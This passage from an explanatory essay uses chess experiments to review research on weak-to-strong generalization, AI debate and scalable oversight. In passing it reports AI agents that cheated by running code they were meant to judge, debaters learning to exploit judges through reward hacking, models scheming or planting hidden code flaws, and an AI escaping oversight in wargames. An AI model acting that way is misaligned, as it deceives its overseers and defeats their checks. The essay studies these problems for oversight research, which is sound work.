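With the smallest supervisors, the chess students recovered almost none of the performance gap, and larger students solved about as many puzzles as smaller ones. When the supervisor was closer in size to the student, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40%. For any given supervisor, PGR was lower for larger students. This trend is discouraging for oversight because people's abilities will stay roughly the same while models improve.

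Training worked better when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. They used the supervisor's answers to train a slightly larger model, that model's answers to train a larger one, and the larger one's answers to train the final student. Each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles. Bootstrapping raised the PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off.

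The other two tasks gave quite different results. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In reward modelling, the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Companies use such predictions to train chatbots.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student | Effect of bootstrapping |
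|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Small gain |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% at small gaps | PGR falls | Clear gain |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | No gain |

Supervision seemed to get easier as the student got stronger on the language tasks but harder on the chess task, so testing only one kind of task would have been misleading. The worst results came from reward modelling, the task closest to how companies supervise their models. The remedies also depended on the task. On the language tasks, rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap between supervisor and student. For reward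 modelling, training the student first on the conversations without the ratings added 10 to 20 points.

Some of the difference may come from the set-up. In the language tasks, the student was given the supervisor's probability for each answer, so it could learn where the supervisor was unsure, but in chess it was given only the supervisor's preferred move. The chess students also made five passes through their training data with no early stopping, while the language students made at most two. Long training on flawed answers can do harm. In reward modelling, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often began to fall during the first pass. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mostly theoretical paper, also advises against training too long on a weak model's answers. However, the reward models made only one pass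 and still did worst, so training length cannot be the main reason for the differences between tasks.

Copying does not fully explain the chess results either. On all three tasks, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the mistakes. But larger chess students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, and their accuracy still did not keep up with the rising accuracy of same-sized models trained on correct answers.

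### Chess games in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues mention in an appendix that the pretraining data for the GPT-4 family included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. The games were in the same move-record format as the puzzles, but they recorded what people had played, including their errors, so they did not directly supply puzzle solutions. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison suggested in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that this data explained why only OpenAI's models played chess well at the time, which is no longer the case.

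*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models played decently in positions resembling those they had probably seen in training. In positions with little relevant training data, their base performance fell to the level of choosing moves at random, and they made illegal moves much more often.

It also affects what a positive PGR means. A student might outperform its supervisor because the weak answers drew out skill it already had, or because it learned something new from them. If the skill came from pretraining, the method may fail for abilities that no person has demonstrated in writing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic. They also tested image models pretrained without labels, so that pretraining could not have revealed the answers. Supervised by an older image classifier,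 these models still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

In chess, the larger models could already solve many puzzles before puzzle training, which supports the first explanation. But supervision did not always draw out this ability. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models had solved without puzzle training. The PGR does not show this drop, because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling.

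Pretraining could also make imitation a bigger problem in future than it was in this study. Models trained on human writing become good at predicting what people will say, so they are more likely to tell their markers what the markers already believe, which is the problem behind ELK. The GPT-4 models had no comparable practice at predicting the output of smaller models. In chess, the rating filter may have made imitation even harder, because it kept weak players' games out of the data.

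*A review of weak to strong generalization*, by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, suggests training a supervisor from scratch and then training a much larger model on its predictions, to test whether weak supervision can teach a model a new skill as well as draw out one it already has. Chess would suit this experiment because a researcher could pretrain two otherwise identical students, one with chess games in its data and one without, and then train both on the same weaker model's answers.

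### No explanations and no deception

The supervisor in this design solves puzzles alone, with no access to the student's moves or explanations and no chance to question the student. This design therefore does not test whether a weak judge can recognise a good answer from a stronger adviser, as the commentary test does. Burns and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to methods in which the supervisor interacts with the strong model. The two could be combined, for example by training the strong model on verdicts reached after a debate.

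The experiment also involves no deception, since the supervisor's mistakes are unintentional and the student has no reason to hide what it can do. The AI Safety Camp review calls using this method on superhuman models a "leap of faith". Developers would have to trust the model on questions whose answers they do not know, and a capable model might recognise which questions those are. Developers also could not calculate the PGR for those questions, because measuring the ceiling requires correct answers.

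### Replications and successors

Most later studies dropped chess, possibly in part because the code released with OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) covers yes-or-no tasks and images but not the chess puzzles. The research group EleutherAI used freely available models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets where the models left room for improvement. Most of its attempts to raise the PGR further did not help consistently. EleutherAI concluded that developers would still need something more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check whether a model had learned the intended task.

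In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. On a task similar to reward modelling, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents cheated, for instance by running the code they were supposed to judge, and the researchers disqualified those entries. The study had no chess task, but a chess version would need a similar precaution, since an agent with access to Stockfish could ignore the supervisor altogether.

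As of early December 2026, *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) appears to be the only successor that kept chess. Its method tries to pick out the supervisor's correct answers before training the student. A small network, the trust function, takes the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The student then trains on the 50,000 answers with the highest estimates. For comparison, other copies of the student trained on 50,000 randomly chosen weak answers or on 50,000 correct answers. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with the PGR for the weak answers, calculated from these scores, in brackets.

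| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Random weak answers | Trusted weak answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-7B | 28.5 | 37.0 (35%) | 41.2 (52%) | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 38.3 (38%) | 41.5 (50%) | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | 6.9 | 27.0 (68%) | 35.4 (97%) | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 38.1 (95%) | 44.1 (113%) | 39.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report higher recovery for the OLMo students, such as 78% instead of 52%, because they measure progress from zero instead of from the supervisor's score. Untrained models score zero in their test, often because they fail to produce a valid move. Unlike in the OpenAI study, the PGR did not fall steadily as student size increased, but the range of sizes was much narrower.

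The Qwen results are surprisingly good for a supervisor that solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. Training may mainly have taught the students to state a move in the right form, which let them use skill they already had. The supervisor probably also did better on the puzzles it labelled than on the test puzzles. If it had solved only 6.9% of the trust function's validation puzzles, always predicting a 6.9% chance of success would have given a mean squared error of 0.064, but the trust function's error on them was 0.113.

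A PGR above 100% means that the "ceiling" was not an upper limit. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, which may have helped some students learn. When the researchers kept the puzzles it selected but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, Qwen3-14B scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the trusted answers, so the choice of puzzles mattered more than the few differences in the answers. The dataset also lists only one solution per puzzle, so it marked some of the supervisor's good moves as wrong, including many that led to checkmate.

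Training through intermediate sizes helped here too, but mostly with the filter. With filtering at every step, Qwen3-14B reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. Without filtering, which is closer to what Burns and colleagues did, the score rose only from 38.1% to 39.1%.

The method needs puzzles with known solutions to train the trust function, so it does not rely on weak supervision alone. In chess, the Qwen trust function ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 91% of the time. A trust function trained on chess and applied to general-knowledge questions did so 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

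## What does and does not carry over to open-ended tasks

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess-trained filter could pick out correct chess answers, but it was hardly better than guessing on general-knowledge questions. Methods for judging chess advice could also fail to transfer to other tasks. Engines can already check chess moves, so the experiments matter only if their lessons apply to tasks that no engine can check.

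*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of them is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think that AI safety research involves many tasks of this kind. By their definition, choosing a chess move is a crisp task, even though most people do it badly.

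### A chess comment and a review of a research plan

Suppose one adviser comments on 4.Bxc6, the bishop capture discussed earlier, and another reviews a plan for a safety experiment. In the experiment, researchers will try to train a language model to be more honest. They will then ask the trained model 500 test questions, ask a copy without that training another 500, and compare the shares of honest answers.

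| Claim about 4.Bxc6 | What could check it | Claim about the research plan | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bishop attacks the knight on c6 | The board | Each model answers 500 questions | The text of the plan |
| 5.Nxe5 does not win a pawn, because of 5...Qd4 | A short line and an engine | The test would usually miss a rise from 70% to 75% | A statistical calculation |
| White wins the pawn ending if the other pieces come off | Playing it out | The training will raise the score | Running the experiment |
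| No other move is clearly better | An engine's scores for all 32 legal moves | No other plan is a better use of the time | Expert opinion |
| Black's two bishops make up for the doubled pawns | Expert opinion | A higher score means a more honest model | Expert opinion and further tests |

The simplest claims are about equally easy to check in both columns. For instance, the statistical claim is true because a standard test at the 5% level would detect a rise of that size only a little over 40% of the time. The columns differ more in the last two rows, because an engine can compare every legal move in seconds but nobody can list every possible research plan.

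Both final claims need judgement, but the one about the research plan matters more. A chess judge can ignore the argument about the bishops and still learn from an engine whether 4.Bxc6 is a good move. The research plan is worthless if a higher score does not mean a more honest model, even if the rest of the review is accurate. Hebbar and colleagues tested their claim-by-claim method only on chess. They offer it as a template for other fields, but say that it needs an exact checker for some claims and expert annotation for the others.

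### Playing out the dispute

Chess advisers who disagree can play the position out. One reader suggested that in the Deception Chess games, the advisers play full games against each other before each move. The player would then copy the next move of whoever won most often. A dishonest adviser could win only by playing well, so the player would get good moves either way. The advisers could also bet on a position and settle the bet by playing it out, so that liars would gradually run out of money.

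Two dishonest advisers could defeat the first scheme if one deliberately lost a game to make the other's bad move look good. A researcher could prevent this by counting only games against a trusted engine, but then the player would hardly need to judge the advice.

Zane's ban on such games was hard to enforce, since advisers who exchange lines are already playing the game in words. The reader therefore proposed limiting each adviser to one recommendation and perhaps one answer to a question from the player. Zane thought this or a shorter clock might work. Either change would make chess more like a problem that nobody can simulate, but it would also make debate much less useful, since an adviser could no longer answer the other's refutation.

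A good result in chess may come from playing out the moves rather than from argument. An experimenter could measure this by giving one group of judges only verbal reasons, another group short lines of play, and a third group games played to the end.

The difference is smaller than it first appears. Playing out a line settles a dispute only if the judge can understand the final position, and even with the engine's analysis, one of Willis's readers could not see why Black was winning. Some research disputes can also be tested, by running code or a small pilot study. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from completed projects, asking them to continue the work, and comparing their results with those of the human researchers. The projects would have to be more recent than the agents' training data, so that the agents could not remember the outcome.

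### Goals, evidence and missing options

Chess players agree on what counts as a win. Zane argued that people supervising AI research would also know their goal, but they could know it without being able to measure progress towards it. Nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how well these predict the system's behaviour. This is like rating chess players by the pieces they capture without ever seeing who wins.

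A single good reply can refute a chess claim, but a safety assessment usually has to combine many uncertain results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal, and ten papers each provide evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall from 1 to 1/1,024, a probability below 0.1%. If all ten repeat the same piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1/2, a probability of 33%. An assessment that treated the repeated evidence as independent would therefore be badly wrong, even if every paper were sound.

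According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way to handle such overlaps. A debate can narrow a dispute to one question, such as how relevant a particular experiment is, but experts may disagree about that too. Splitting up the problem still helps if people can judge the parts better than the whole. Researchers don't yet know whether people can, and they won't find out from chess debates, because the verdict on one line can settle the whole dispute.

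A chess judge can also see all the pieces, and a patient one could look through the 32 legal moves for one that the adviser failed to mention. But a reviewer of a research plan may leave out a rival explanation that isn't on any list the judge could check. In practice, chess judges miss omissions too, and Willis's most careful reader never asked about the capture his choice depended on. An experimenter could hide some of the pieces, as in the chess variant Kriegspiel, but could then no longer get the right answer from an ordinary engine score.

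Chess players often find out quickly that advice was bad, which gives them a chance to learn whom to distrust. Max, for example, lost his queen one move after following Blake's suggestion. Scientific errors can take much longer to discover. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In AI safety, people might discover an error only after releasing a dangerous system. Of the differences between chess and open-ended tasks, this is the easiest to remove from a chess experiment, because researchers can use separate positions and not tell the judge the results.

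Chess also has the advantage of abundant human analysis, which other fields may lack. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* collected about 25,000 annotated examples from books and online forums and kept about 10,000, after discarding low-quality comments and those that contradicted an engine, for example by praising a blunder. People have also written many reviews of scientific work, but there is no engine to filter out the mistaken ones.

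A chess model trained on human analysis may also make mostly familiar mistakes, while AI systems doing research may make stranger ones. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which could tip off the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Training on human approval adds to the problem, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Chess experiments could partly reproduce these unfamiliar mistakes by limiting the analyst's training data, as the ELCK proposal suggests, or by using a variant with new rules and no human literature.

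### Rewarding what can be checked

Much of a chess commentary can be checked, so one could train a model by rewarding correct claims, but the model could then learn just to list where the pieces stand. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of accuracy and coverage do not assess whether a claim was worth making. Even the best commentary they tested left out many of the experts' points.

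*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from training models to give accurate long answers. Rewarding accuracy alone led to short answers with little detail. Also rewarding detail could still produce irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes correctly called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed facts about immigration law.

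Chen and colleagues then used this reward:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight on detail, and μ sets the weight on R. Suppose two answers have the same R. With no reward for detail, an answer with 10 correct claims out of 10 scores 10/11, or 0.91, and beats one with 40 correct out of 50, which scores 40/51, or 0.78. The longer answer wins once λ is above about 0.095.

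Across six sets of questions, the trained model's rate of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts without becoming less helpful overall. So training on checkable claims doesn't have to produce trivia. However, R depends on a judge that can recognise a relevant answer. Judging relevance is fairly easy for a question about a lawyer but much harder for a research plan, where the judge may not understand the most relevant claims.

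*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied debate on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using a weaker model as the judge. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task better, for example by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. According to the paper, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or arguments that only sound plausible in subjects without checkable answers, and debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

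*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when debaters' statements are true and the verdict is correct, they can still influence people by choosing which evidence to present and how to frame it. This matters little if the judge only has to choose a chess move. But someone who reads a research review also forms opinions about what to fund next, and an accurate review could steer those opinions without affecting the verdict on the plan.

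### A gap in information or a gap in skill

An adviser can know more than a judge because it has read something the judge has not (an information gap) or because it understands the same information better (a skill gap). Chess mainly tests the skill gap, because both see the same board. A sequence of moves that the judge had not considered is a kind of new information, but the judge still needs skill to evaluate the resulting position.

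Much of the early evidence for debate came from experiments in which debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave debaters science fiction stories that the judge could not read. The judge chose between two answers to a question about the story. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the program marked as genuine. Consultants defended a wrong answer half the time. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and debaters.

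Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. Debate did not help, partly because GPT-4, now several generations old, was bad at defending wrong answers.

Judges also had to say how sure they were. They scored log₂(p), where p was the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the session. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. On average, judges beat that score only after human debates, where they averaged −0.89. In the other three conditions, they averaged between −1.16 and −1.24.

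Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to differences in reasoning skill. A judge can read the passage an honest debater shows them, but may not understand the right line when an honest chess adviser shows it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also used hidden stories. Training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, whereas training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

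Kenton and colleagues compared both kinds of gap in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the advisers could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, including mathematics and logic, the judge and the advisers saw the same text. The last task used images. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the same model and three weaker ones acted as judges.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A better test is whether debate beats having the judge answer alone. When the article was hidden, it did for every judge except the weakest, although simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On the five text tasks with no hidden article, the results were mixed:

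| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, as strong as the debaters | Worse |

Most of debate's advantage when the articles were hidden from the judge disappeared when the judge could see everything. These models are old, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the comparison shows that results from a single type of task can be misleading.

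When the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, it chose the wrong one on 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were much better at noticing these wrong answers in a debate than in a consultancy, but they were also somewhat less likely to accept the model's correct answers.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a skill gap using newer models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a program can check. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, which made consultancy a fairer comparison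 than in the earlier studies.

The gains in the table are in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
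| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |

The result for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The two small differences could easily be due to chance.

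Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In both pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked less often when there was a critic. Because neither condition was met in those pairs, the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough on its own. A chess experiment could test them separately, because a researcher can set the critic's playing strength and choose whether the judge must replay each line before giving a verdict.

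Later rounds of argument made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts in the three pairs that benefited. This may be partly because a single input that makes a program fail is a complete refutation. In chess, a strong reply can often be answered, and so can that answer, so further rounds may be more useful. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could also find hidden assumptions in scientific proposals, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

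### Ratings for overseers

Chess ratings measure how well people play, which may differ from how well they judge explanations or deceive others. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave language models separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for escaping oversight. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, to measure the models' general ability.

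| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | Helps judges, but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Helps both, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Helps attackers much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | Helps overseers, but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

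Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while overseers who acted at random elsewhere would almost never win. The estimates come from curves fitted to the ratings. They assume a chain with the best number of steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues did not test such chains directly.

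In the coding game, more capable attackers did better mainly because they wrote more flaws that worked. A working flaw was no more likely to escape detection if a stronger model had written it. A low success rate for overseers can therefore reflect the attackers' competence rather than their skill at deception.

A researcher could apply the same method to chess commentary. The judge would win by accepting an explanation of a good move or rejecting an explanation of a bad one, and the adviser would win by persuading the judge to do the opposite. Comparing players' ratings in each role with their playing strength would show whether they improve more as judges or as deceivers as they get stronger. Two players 400 points apart in playing strength, where the weaker has an expected score of 0.09 per game, might be much closer in judging ability.

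### Do results agree across tasks?

The studies' results agree only in part. Debate beat consultancy on all of Kenton and colleagues' tasks. In Michael and colleagues' study, it did so with human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters, and it did not do so in two of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs. In Engels and colleagues' debates, more capable models were better judges on three sets of questions, but not noticeably on a fourth. As the student model grew larger, weak-to-strong training showed opposite trends on chess puzzles and language tasks.

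This is direct evidence against relying on any one task, including chess. If results for stories do not predict results for logic problems, there is little reason to expect results for chess to predict results for research plans.

The studies also differ in their models, rules and comparisons, so differences between the tasks may not explain all of the disagreement. Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence that the task matters, because they used the same debaters and much the same procedure across tasks.

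Elasky and colleagues' two conditions seem more likely to carry over to other tasks than the 14-point gain does. The second, whether judges check the critic's claims, is easy to measure on any task. The first is harder to measure for research plans, because testing whether a critic recognises good plans better than a judge does requires knowing which plans are good. The completed projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest using could show which plans were good in some cases, but only for research that people were able to finish and evaluate.

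### Is chess the easier case?

The usual defence of chess experiments is that a method that fails at chess will probably fail elsewhere, because in chess the goal is clear, the facts are visible and an engine can supply the answer. Success at chess is much weaker evidence that a method will work elsewhere. Miller and colleagues warned that developers who had learned to outwit a chess oracle might become overconfident about a general one.

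An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on research plans. If it works there, it has a 90% chance of working in chess, and if it does not, a 60% chance. Success in chess raises the 50% to 60%:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

Failure lowers it to 20%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

The 90% figure depends on chess being easier in every way that matters. If chess has difficulties of its own, a method that works on research plans might have only a 60% chance of working in chess, compared with 50% for a method that doesn't work on them. If we started out 50% confident that a method works on research plans, success in chess would raise that estimate to about 55% and failure would lower it to about 44%, so neither result would change the estimate much.

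Chess does seem harder in some ways, because the reason for a move may be a long calculation with no short summary, as in the nineteen half-moves that Willis's readers could not follow. Scientific arguments can be just as difficult, but people usually write them for other people to check. Code can also be easier to check, since a critic can offer a failing input that even a weak judge can try.

A chess player must choose one move, usually with a clock running, and cannot take it back. Someone who doubts a research plan can ask for a pilot study, consult another specialist, fund two plans or postpone the decision. Many flawed plans can also be repaired, whereas good advice is unlikely to save a chess game after a player loses their queen.

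Lying may be easier in chess too. A dishonest adviser needs only one wrong evaluation at the end of an otherwise accurate line. Someone who invents a research result may have to make it fit the data, the code and earlier publications, which gives a critic more places to find a contradiction. The critic loses this advantage if the lie is a judgement, such as an estimate of how well an honesty test predicts real behaviour.

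How much a failure in chess should count therefore depends on its cause. If judges fail because they cannot read the notation or run out of time, the method could still work for people reviewing a research plan over several weeks. It would be more worrying if judges had plenty of time, replayed every line and still believed the dishonest adviser because they could not evaluate the final position. Research reviewers will face the same problem whenever a decision depends on a judgement they are not skilled enough to make.
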